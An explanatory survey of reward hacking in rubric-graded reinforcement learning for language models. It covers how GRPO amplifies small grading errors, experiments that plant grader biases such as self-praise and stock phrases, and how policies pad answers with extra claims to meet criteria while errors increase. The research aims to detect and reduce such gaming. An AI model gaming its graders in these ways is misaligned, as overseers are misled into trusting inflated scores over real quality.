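# How language models game rubric-graded rewards in open-ended tasks

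## What is a rubric-graded reward, and what is gaming it?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can score an answer by comparing the final result with a key or running the code against a set of tests. A rubric-graded reward extends this method to tasks that have no such check. For each prompt, people or another language model write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A second language model, the grader, marks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the score used to train the first model, the policy. Gaming the reward means raising that score in ways that do not serve the quality the rubric's writers had in mind.

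Medical advice is a good example of a task without an automatic check. A parent who asks what to do about a toddler's fever could get many good answers that share hardly a sentence, and two answers with nearly the same facts may differ in whether they mention a symptom that calls for an ambulance. *Health-SCORE* (2026), a paper on rubrics for medical models, contrasts open-ended questions like this, which may have several valid solutions, with licensing-exam questions, on which models already come close to experts. Research plans are even harder to check, because testing one means carrying it out, which can take months, and a sound plan may still end in a null result. An answer to such tasks can also be good in some ways and poor in others. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) lists factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety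 and reasoning quality as separate parts of quality.

The older substitute for a check is a reward model, a network that learns from many human comparisons to give any answer a single score, without reasons. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that such models tend to rely on superficial features like length and formatting. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, make a similar complaint about artefacts of the labelling process. A rubric, a term from educational measurement, at least puts the standard in writing. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field, define a rubric as a set of criteria that are explicit, organised, separable from one another, and open to independent checking. In the most fine-grained rubrics, each criterion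 is a yes-or-no question about the answer.

Good criteria take a lot of work to write. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a test of medical conversation that appears throughout this literature. That is about ten criteria per conversation. Training sets are often larger, and language models now write many of their rubrics.

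### One training step

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the policy receives only the prompt and writes 16 answers. The grader receives the prompt, one answer and the whole rubric, and returns a true-or-false verdict with a short explanation for each criterion. Under its instructions, an answer must satisfy every part of a criterion, but one example is enough where the criterion lists examples after words like "such as". If a criterion describes something undesirable, "true" means that it is present.

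A formula then turns the verdicts into a reward. For one answer to one prompt it reads:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k\;+\;\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{d}|w_k|}$$

*R* is the reward, and the rubric has *d* criteria, numbered *k* = 1 to *d*. Criterion *k* has weight *w<sub>k</sub>*, which is positive if the criterion describes something desirable and negative if it describes something undesirable; |*w<sub>k</sub>*| is the weight without its sign. The grader's verdict *g<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the grader judges that the criterion is true of the answer and 0 if not. The left-hand sum adds the weights of the desirable features the grader found, and the right-hand sum adds the weights, without their signs, of the undesirable features it did not find. Dividing by the sum of all the |*w<sub>k</sub>*| keeps *R* between 0 and 1.

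Suppose the rubric for the toddler's fever has four items: naming the symptoms that need emergency care (weight 5), giving a paracetamol dose by body weight (3), recommending fluids (2), and recommending aspirin (−4), which can cause a rare and dangerous illness in children. An answer earns 4 points on the last item by not recommending aspirin. Answer A names the emergency symptoms, recommends fluids, and leaves out both the dose and aspirin, so it earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 of 14 points, or 0.79. Answer B covers all three desirable items but also recommends aspirin, so it earns 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 of 14 points, or 0.71. Without the aspirin item, only 10 points are available, and B beats A by 1.0 to 0.7 even though it still contains the dangerous recommendation.

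Even with the penalty, A leads by only one point. If the rubric's writers add another desirable item, worth 2 points, that B covers and A does not, B leads 12/16 to 11/16 despite its aspirin error. In a weighted sum, extra coverage can offset an error unless the penalty is large enough.

HealthBench calculates scores differently. It subtracts penalties from the points earned and divides by only the positive points available, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains. A would get 7/10, B would get 6/10, and an answer whose penalties exceeded the points it earned would score below zero. An empty answer would get zero, whereas the formula above gives it 4/14 for not recommending aspirin. For any single prompt, both rules rank answers in the same order because one is a shifted and rescaled version of the other.

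In practice the right-hand sum is often empty. All the weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' own training data are positive. Gunjal and colleagues include common errors, which they call pitfalls, but phrase them positively ("The response avoids misinformation"). They give pitfalls a weight of 0.9, compared with 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. This has the same effect on the sum as a negative weight, but the grader has to confirm that the error is absent.

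The rewards then go to the training algorithm, usually group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. GRPO groups all the answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the answer's advantage. It then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) somewhat more probable in answers with a positive advantage and somewhat less probable in answers with a negative one. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, GRPO limits how much the training objective can gain from shifting a token's probability in one update, and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

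An answer's score therefore matters only relative to the scores of the other answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason GRPO runs often sample many answers per prompt; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. In the smallest possible group, with only answers A and B, A's advantage is +1 and B's is −1 when the rubric includes the aspirin item. Without that item the signs swap, and training pushes the policy towards aspirin as hard as it would otherwise have pushed it away.

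The same subtraction determines which grading errors distort training. If the grader wrongly credits all 16 answers with meeting a criterion, the error adds the same amount to each score, and the subtraction removes it. But if the grader wrongly credits only the answers that contain a certain phrase, those answers gain an advantage over the others, and training makes the phrase more common.

### Where the method came from

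Mahmoud and colleagues trace the idea to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that guided training with one fixed set of principles for every task. Two papers from July 2025 made the criteria specific to each prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a language model turns each of 130,000 user instructions into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, each with an importance weight from 0 to 100. A grader scores every item, with help from a small program when code can check the requirement, such as counting commas. The pipeline then takes pairs of answers, labels the one with the higher weighted score as preferred, and trains the policy on those preferences instead of using GRPO.

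Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics to compute the reward in GRPO training. For about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, they had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from reference answers. They then used these rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They also showed that automatically checking an answer against a key is a special case of their reward, where the only criterion, with weight 1, is that the answer matches the key.

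Gunjal and colleagues reported at the ICLR conference in 2026 that their best variant improved on training with a rubric-free 1-to-10 rating by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. In that variant, the grader read the rubric and gave one overall rating, without using a weighted sum.

The larger gain, on HealthBench, calls for some caution because that test is also graded by rubric. Its criteria came from physicians rather than the training rubrics, which helps, but GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and evaluation. Any habit that this grader over-credits would raise both the training reward and the HealthBench score. The gain was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test whose answer key makes it much less vulnerable to this problem. The HealthBench gain may still reflect better answers, but a higher rubric score is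 not enough to show that.

By 2026 the method had spread well beyond medicine. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) applies expert-written rubrics to instruction following and to agents that carry out multi-step tasks. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) also uses rubrics to train agents. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with models that search for and assemble evidence. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), the output is a web application, and the criteria specify what a page should contain when it loads and what should happen after a click.

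Many of these systems combine the rubric score with other signals. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), another project on research agents, adds rewards for format, citation quality and use of search tools. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores with an overall rating and with code that checks hard constraints. The training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) apply a length penalty outside the rubric, deducting up to 0.5 from the reward for answers longer than 4,096 tokens. The controlled experiments on gaming mostly use small open models (7 to 32 billion parameters in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments), so their numbers may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

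### What counts as gaming

The wider name for the problem is reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Their formal version concerns pairs of reward functions. Write *J*<sub>1</sub>(π) and *J*<sub>2</sub>(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under each of the two. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

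$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, some change of policy raises the score on one measure and lowers it on the other. Moving from answer A to answer B is such a change once the aspirin item is removed.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, any change in behaviour that raises the reward leaves at least as many rooms clean. If it counts only the attic, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning both of the other rooms. The example suggests that omissions are safe as long as everything left out matters less, combined, than any single thing included. A ten-item rubric for medical advice seems unlikely to pass that test. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, across all policies including those that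 randomise, any two reward functions are hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order.

Hackability is therefore close to universal, so it cannot be used to judge whether a particular training run went wrong. That judgment requires looking at how the run changed the answers. It also makes sense to extend the definition of gaming slightly to include cases where the score rises but quality does not. Gaming does not require intent. The policy in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs never sees the rubric, and the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well.

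Reward hacking also includes agents exploiting bugs in their environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats this separately from exploiting flaws in the reward signal, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. A policy that only writes text has little environment to exploit, so the flaws it can exploit are mainly in the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues divide these into two kinds: the grader may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may omit something that matters.

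Grader error occurs if, for example, answer A mentions paracetamol without a dose but the grader credits the dosage item anyway, raising A's reward from 11/14 to a perfect score. To detect such cases, Mahmoud and colleagues keep the prompt, the answer and the rubric fixed and change only the grader. They compare the training grader with a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Any gap between the training grader's reward and the panel's must come from the grading. They acknowledge that the panel is not ground truth, and it could make some of the same mistakes as the grader it checks.

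Even perfect grading can't make up for a requirement the rubric omits. The deleted aspirin item is one example. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes a real one from early in the project, when policies sometimes gave a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The project then added a requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight of 100, that the response address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a fitting tone. To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues have strong models compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. If the models favour the trained policy with the rubric but the original policy without it, the rubric is probably missing something that matters.

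The distinction matters in practice because a better grader fixes only grader error, while an omission persists until someone rewrites the rubric or adds another term to the reward. The distinction is not always clear. If the dosage item had read "discusses fever medicine", the grader would have been right to give credit for naming paracetamol without a dose, and the fault would have been in the criterion.

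## How does training find an exploit that nobody taught?

A policy can learn to exploit a weakness in its grader without any prior information about it. If the policy happens to write an answer that the grader scores too highly, training reinforces that answer like any other high-scoring answer. In GRPO, even a very small grading error can be enough, because the algorithm rescales the scores within each group of answers.

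### How a small error becomes a large signal

Suppose the policy writes four equally good answers about the toddler's fever. Three of them score 0.6. The fourth ends with "keep a close eye on her", which the grader wrongly accepts as advice on when to call a doctor. That criterion is worth a tenth of the total, so the fourth answer scores 0.7. The group's average is 0.625, which puts the fourth answer 0.075 above it and the others 0.025 below. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation σ:

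$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{3(-0.025)^2+(0.075)^2}{4}}\approx 0.043,\qquad \frac{0.075}{\sigma}\approx +1.7,\qquad \frac{-0.025}{\sigma}\approx -0.6$$

An excellent answer that scored 1.0 against three scores of 0.6 would also get +1.7, because the size of the gap cancels out. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, proves in general that one reward slightly above a set of equal rewards gets the same advantage as a full success among failures. The paper's standard deviation divides by *G* − 1, where *G* is the number of answers, which gives the top answer here +1.5 and the other three −0.5 each. The top answer's advantage is then (*G* − 1)/√*G*, which reaches 3.75 in a group of 16.

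Without the grader's mistake, all four answers would have scored 0.6 and the group would not have changed the policy, so the error supplies the group's entire training signal. The same error does much less harm when the answers differ in quality. If four answers deserve 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the second has an advantage of −0.45. If the grader wrongly adds 0.1 to its score, the advantage rises to −0.12, so training still discourages that answer, but less strongly. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training agents, derives a similar result for random noise: dividing by the standard deviation makes updates disproportionately noisy on prompts where rewards hardly vary.

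GRPO usually gives every token in an answer the same advantage, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. Within this one group, the algorithm therefore cannot identify which sentence raised the score, so it makes the whole fourth answer more probable. Over thousands of groups, the over-rewarded sentence keeps appearing in high-scoring answers while the rest of their text varies. The updates to the other text largely cancel out, while the updates that favor that sentence add up.

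For the same reason, consistent grading errors do more damage than random ones. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models grader error as independent noise on each answer. This noise can give an answer a negative advantage when it deserved a positive one, most often when the answer is close to the group's average. But the noise doesn't favour any particular wording, so it probably mainly slows learning.

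Some variants of GRPO treat the standard deviation differently, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this as the step that changes what the algorithm optimises. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that not dividing by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of answers when a learned reward model supplied noisy scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. In the fever example, the advantages would shrink to +0.075 and −0.025, and groups with real differences in quality would have much more influence on training. The signs would stay the same, though, so training would still favour the sentence whose reward was too high.

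### Planting a bias and watching it spread

In ordinary training nobody knows all of a grader's quirks, or the true quality of each answer, which makes this process hard to observe. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get round both problems by adding a quirk themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, one grader scores each answer against the rubric, and another checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature. The reward is

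$$R_{\text{proxy}}=R_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where *R*<sub>clean</sub> is the rubric score and *b* is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not. The policy trains on *R*<sub>proxy</sub>, while the researchers track *R*<sub>clean</sub> separately.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Qwen3.5-27B did both grading jobs. On each dataset, they tested four features: particular words or phrases, a warm tone with good wishes, praise for the answer within the answer itself, and a rigid three-part layout. For the first feature, the rewarded wording was a family of words around "empower" on VerInstruct and closing lines containing "feel free" on HealthBench.

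Gaming appeared in six of these eight settings. The policy did not learn the warm tone on VerInstruct or the three-part layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features are so rare in answers to those tasks that the policy hardly ever produced them, and that longer training might have changed the outcome. They did not test this, but it fits with GRPO, which can only reinforce text that the policy sometimes writes.

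Wang and colleagues estimate when gaming begins using two measurements at each training step. The first is the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score. Because the bonus is either 0.5 or nothing, a gap of 0.08 means that 16 per cent of answers earned it. The second is the share of top-scoring answers (those with a proxy reward of at least 0.99) in which a fixed text-matching rule finds the feature. They smooth both measurements over five steps and find the first step at which both pass their thresholds. Because any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, they try 12, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shares of 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent. They take the most common result as the onset and the earliest and latest results as its range.

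| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset step (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No gaming | – | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 |
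| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Layout | No gaming | – | – |

Both measurements track how far the feature has spread, whether or not the clean score falls. The onset therefore marks when an exploit became common, not necessarily when answers got worse. The evidence for harm comes from the training curves, where the clean score levelled off or fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. The clean grader may have quirks of its own, since "clean" means only that its score contains no planted bonus. To check it, two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps by hand. Their scores differed from the clean grader's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

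Separate benchmarks confirm most of the damage. The table shows scores on IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the VerInstruct runs and on HealthBench for the others. Training on the clean score alone raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3, but all three policies that gamed VerInstruct finished below 31.7. On HealthBench, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policies that learned the phrase or the tone still improved a little, but the one that learned self-praise lost almost seven points.

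This was much less visible on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers. The self-praising VerInstruct policy scored 10.5, higher than the cleanly trained policy's 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the comparing model tends to pick answers with some of the same features that the policies had learned to overuse.

These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism, but only weak evidence for how fast it works. The bonus equals half of the whole rubric score and depends on the same feature on every prompt, and few natural grading errors are likely to be as large or as consistent. The policy is also small, at 4 billion parameters.

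### Why some exploits appear early

The onsets run from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how often each feature occurs in good answers near the start of training, which they measure with an odds ratio:

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p_{\text{good}}}{1-p_{\text{good}}}\div\frac{p_{\text{poor}}}{1-p_{\text{poor}}}$$

Here *p*<sub>good</sub> and *p*<sub>poor</sub> are the shares of good and poor answers that have the feature. An answer counts as good if its clean score is above 0.5. The data come from the first 60 steps, before gaming began in any run. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones. The ratio for self-praise, 0.53, would result if, for instance, 10 per cent of poor answers and 5.6 per cent of good ones contained self-praise.

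Within each task, features with higher odds ratios always appeared earlier. This is plausibly because training that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever else those answers contain, so a feature common in good answers spreads before the bonus has had much effect. A feature common in poor answers can spread only once the bonus outweighs those answers' lower clean scores.

However, six runs is a small sample, and the odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is overall. Wang and colleagues use rarity to explain why two runs showed no gaming, and rarity could also have delayed self-praise.

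Their tests of bias strength cast more doubt on the rule. They repeated two settings, the HealthBench phrase and the VerInstruct layout, with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, and concluded that features with lower odds ratios took longer to emerge at every strength. Their figures fit this only at the original bonus of 0.5, and even that result reverses if the ratio comes from the first 30 steps instead of the first 60. With a bonus of 0.3, the phrase had the lower odds ratio (0.79 against 0.88) but emerged first, at step 133 against 316. With a bonus of 1.0, the phrase again had the lower ratio (0.87 against 0.95) and again emerged first, at step 70 against 262.

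The phrase spread earlier when the bonus was larger. It reached 20 per cent prevalence at step 139 with the smallest bonus, step 93 with the middle one and step 80 with the largest. The layout reached 20 per cent at about step 170 regardless of the bonus. Its official onset still moved from step 316 to step 262 as the bonus grew, but some of that shift may come from how onset is defined, because a larger bonus produces the same reward gap with fewer answers.

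The layout also spread slowly after the policy found it. It took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent at every bonus, whereas the phrase went from 20 to 60 per cent in 18 to 29 steps. To find out why, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature 300 times. It produced the words in 100 per cent of trials, the tone in 98.7 per cent and self-praise in 95 per cent, but the layout in only 66 per cent. They conclude that a policy exploits a bias more slowly if it finds the rewarded feature hard to write. The conclusion is reasonable but rests on a single slow feature. How reliably a model can write a feature on request is also a poor guide to when gaming will start, since self-praise was easy to produce but appeared last on both tasks.

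### The precedent in learned reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same divergence between proxy reward and quality in learned reward models, before rubric-graded training existed. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a small model and used the large one to measure true quality.

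At first both scores rose. After a certain point the large model's score fell, while the small model's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues describe the large model's score *R* as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those it gave before training. For reinforcement learning, and for the simpler method of sampling *n* answers and keeping the one that scores best, they found

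$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In the best-of-*n* formula, quality peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality began to decline later. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

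Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because policies move towards kinds of answer that the reward model did not see in its own training. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, for example, the reward model may go on rewarding length when extra text no longer helps. Random errors alone would not explain the fall, because under simple assumptions about the noise, quality still rises, but by less than the reward suggests. Gao and colleagues also judged their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so over-optimisation evidently does not need that ability.

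GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model may not prevent this. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, which used an older algorithm, a similar penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the quality reached at a given distance from the starting policy, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

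### Do rubrics resist over-optimisation better?

A rubric limits the reward to stated qualities, so accidental features such as length should affect it less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Chasing the Tail* that rubric-based rewards substantially reduce over-optimisation. They support this with a theoretical argument and training runs.

The theory concerns where grading errors do most harm. Suppose that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the starting policy's answers, and that the proxy reward shuffles these values without changing their overall spread. Write *q*(*u*) for the true quality of an answer whose proxy reward is *u*, and τ for the strength of the penalty on drifting from the starting policy. After optimal training, the expected quality is

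$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\tau}\,du}{\tau\,(e^{1/\tau}-1)}$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to answers with high proxy rewards. With τ = 0.1, an answer at the top counts about 148 times as much as one in the middle. In Zhang and colleagues' calculations, when the proxy misranked the best answers, results collapsed as the policy moved further from its starting point. A proxy that ranked only the top 10 per cent correctly came close to the ideal result after a moderate amount of training.

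This result applies to any reward, whether or not it comes from a rubric. It assumes that answers of equal quality receive equal proxy rewards, so it excludes the fever example, where one of four equally good answers scores higher because of a stray sentence. The theory covers the harm from ranking good answers wrongly, but not the harm from rewarding a feature unrelated to quality.

Zhang and colleagues try to make rubrics better at separating strong answers. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone, then compares two strong answers and revises the rubric to capture the difference between them. In one medical case, two answers that correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye both scored 18 out of 20. The revision added criteria, including one for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and the answers then scored 25 and 22 out of 27. Fewer ties should also help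 with the GRPO problem, because a stray grading error matters most when nothing else separates the answers.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. In longer runs on health and finance questions, they found less over-optimisation when the rubrics had been revised using better and more varied answers. This shows that better rubrics resist over-optimisation longer than worse ones. The runs did not include a learned reward model, so they do not show whether rubrics in general resist it longer than reward models do.

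The only direct comparison between rubrics and learned reward models is in an appendix, and it covers scores at the end of training on health questions. A reward model trained on the policy's own answers led to a win rate of 26.8 per cent, against 21.7 per cent for the initial rubrics, but their HealthBench scores were almost equal, at 0.304 and 0.300. The best revised rubrics beat both, with 34.4 per cent and 0.351. The strongest reward model, which also learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, reached 30.7 per cent and 0.303.

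The revised rubrics may have done better partly because they had better material, as their revisions drew on answers from 16 leading models. The reward models had little training data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other groups have used up to 20 million examples, compared with about 10,000 answers of each kind here, but argue that so much data is hard to obtain in specialised fields like medicine. A fair test of their broader claim would need long training runs against both kinds of reward, with an independent measure of quality throughout.

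The revisions may also create new ways to game the rubrics. Zhang and colleagues sorted the changes that GPT-4.1 made to the health rubrics, and the largest group, 16.7 per cent, required explicit statements, justifications or declarations. A policy can often meet such a requirement by adding a sentence.

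## Why do answers grow until they touch every criterion?

Most criteria in current rubrics reward an answer for including something, and few reward leaving something out. A policy that never sees its rubric can't target particular criteria, but each fact it adds has some chance of meeting one. In medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers nearly tripled in length during training and met more of the rubric's criteria. Yet strong models that compared the answers without the rubric usually preferred the ones from before training.

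### What the criteria reward

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for 500 medical prompts, about 26 per prompt, by what the grader has to check. Presence criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, absence criteria carried 8.6 per cent, and 1.1 per cent fitted neither group. The table also shows how much of each category's weight the answers earned before and after training.

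| What the criterion checks | Type | Share of weight | Earned before | Earned after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific assertion | Presence | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | Presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | Presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
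| **All presence criteria** | | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Avoidance of particular content | Absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Freedom from factual errors | Absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence criteria** | | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Scores on presence criteria rose 14.9 percentage points, while scores on absence criteria fell 2.0. Because presence criteria carry ten times the weight, they account for nearly all of the 13.5-point rise in the overall score. Safety disclaimers rose most. More than half of the presence weight was still unearned at the end, so the answers were far from touching every criterion. Adding material could still have raised the reward.

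A typical presence criterion requires the answer to include a true statement, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. But the criterion covers only that statement, so a false sentence next to it doesn't lower the score unless another criterion penalizes it. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubrics end up this way because a writer can list the facts an answer should include, but can hardly list every way the answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

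HealthBench is less lopsided, with 76.1 per cent of its weight on presence criteria and 22.5 per cent on absence criteria under the same classification. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-generated search summaries, counted criteria instead of weighing them. Of the 41,180 HealthBench criteria it used, 28,962 (70 per cent) described content to show and 12,218 (30 per cent) content to avoid.

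### What one more claim is worth

Some invented numbers show how such a rubric encourages padding. Take a rubric worth 100 points, with a single accuracy item worth 3.6 points, the same share of weight that correctness criteria had in the table. The policy adds one claim to its answer. The claim has a 10 per cent chance of meeting an unmet criterion worth 5 points and a 15 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, the grader notices half the time, and the answer loses the accuracy item. The expected change in score is

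$$0.10\times 5\;-\;0.15\times 0.5\times 3.6\;=\;0.50-0.27\;=\;+0.23$$

The claim is worth adding, even though it is more likely to be false than to meet a criterion. Once the accuracy item is gone, the answer can't lose it again, so every further claim brings the full 0.50. For *n* extra claims, with *p* standing for the chance that the grader notices a false one, the expected gain is

$$0.5\,n-3.6\left[1-(1-0.15\,p)^n\right]$$

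| Extra claims | Expected false claims | Gain if the grader notices half | Gain if the grader notices all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | +0.23 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 1.5 | +3.05 | +2.11 |
| 20 | 3 | +7.16 | +6.54 |

With a perfect grader, adding one claim slightly lowers the expected score, but adding ten raises it, because the loss can never exceed 3.6 points. Better grading alone therefore doesn't remove the incentive to add claims. This calculation assumes that each new claim has the same chance of meeting a criterion. In practice, that chance should fall as the answer covers the obvious points, which would eventually slow its growth.

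The real data give some support to the idea that further errors carry no extra penalty. Before training, the answers earned only 36.2 per cent of the weight on correctness, so they had already lost nearly two thirds of the credit that errors could take away. That may be why scores on the correctness criteria didn't fall during training even though the number of false claims rose.

### How the answers changed

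In the run shown in the first table, average answer length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Grader error probably played a fairly small part in this increase, because the grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the reference panel on 92 per cent of medical criteria. With a weaker grader, medical answers became 4.1 times as long, which probably brought many of them close to the 2,000-token limit.

Mahmoud and colleagues also extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. Hard prompts tend to produce answers that meet fewer criteria and contain more errors, so pooling all the answers makes coverage look unrelated to error or even protective against it. They therefore subtracted each prompt's average from its values, leaving only the changes during training. After this adjustment, presence satisfaction correlated with length (0.53), the number of claims (0.44)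 and the number of incorrect claims (0.20), but had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were wrong (−0.01). Absence satisfaction had almost no correlation with length.

The added claims therefore seem to have been about as reliable as the original ones, and errors increased mainly because there were more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim that the mix of criteria caused these changes, and the correlations can't show that it did, since any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate whether or not one affects the other. They also ran each configuration only once. A better test of causation would be to train again with more weight on absence criteria, which they propose as future work.

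*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a test in which two models gave concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. The median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters for one model and from about 820 to 2,500 for the other, and both models' scores rose with it. Neither model was trained between the short answers and the long ones, so the instruction to write more must have raised the scores.

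*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) concludes that graders give credit for the criteria an answer covers rather than for length itself, and that longer answers usually cover more. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher with all six graders tested. But one family of models averaged about 230 characters per answer and another about 520, and their average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. A writer who knows what matters can cover the criteria briefly, but writing more may be easier for a small policy that can't see the rubric.

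GRPO does not always lengthen answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares three rewards for models that answer questions about sound. When the reward depended only on the final result, responses shrank almost to nothing. When it was based on rubrics and had no length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable, without a matching gain in correctness. Adding a length penalty to the rubric-based reward kept response length steady.

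*Health-SCORE* reports that rubric rewards made answers shorter. Answers averaged 683 tokens from the original model, 425 after training on physicians' rubrics, and 364 after training on the paper's own criteria, one of which penalises long or redundant answers. The original answers were already long, and some of the tasks, such as reformatting a clinical note, leave little room for useful additions. In one example, the original model invented findings from an ear examination, and the trained model left them out. The paper warns that a short answer can still game its rubric, for instance with templated phrasing.

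### The same answers with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues' three reference models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

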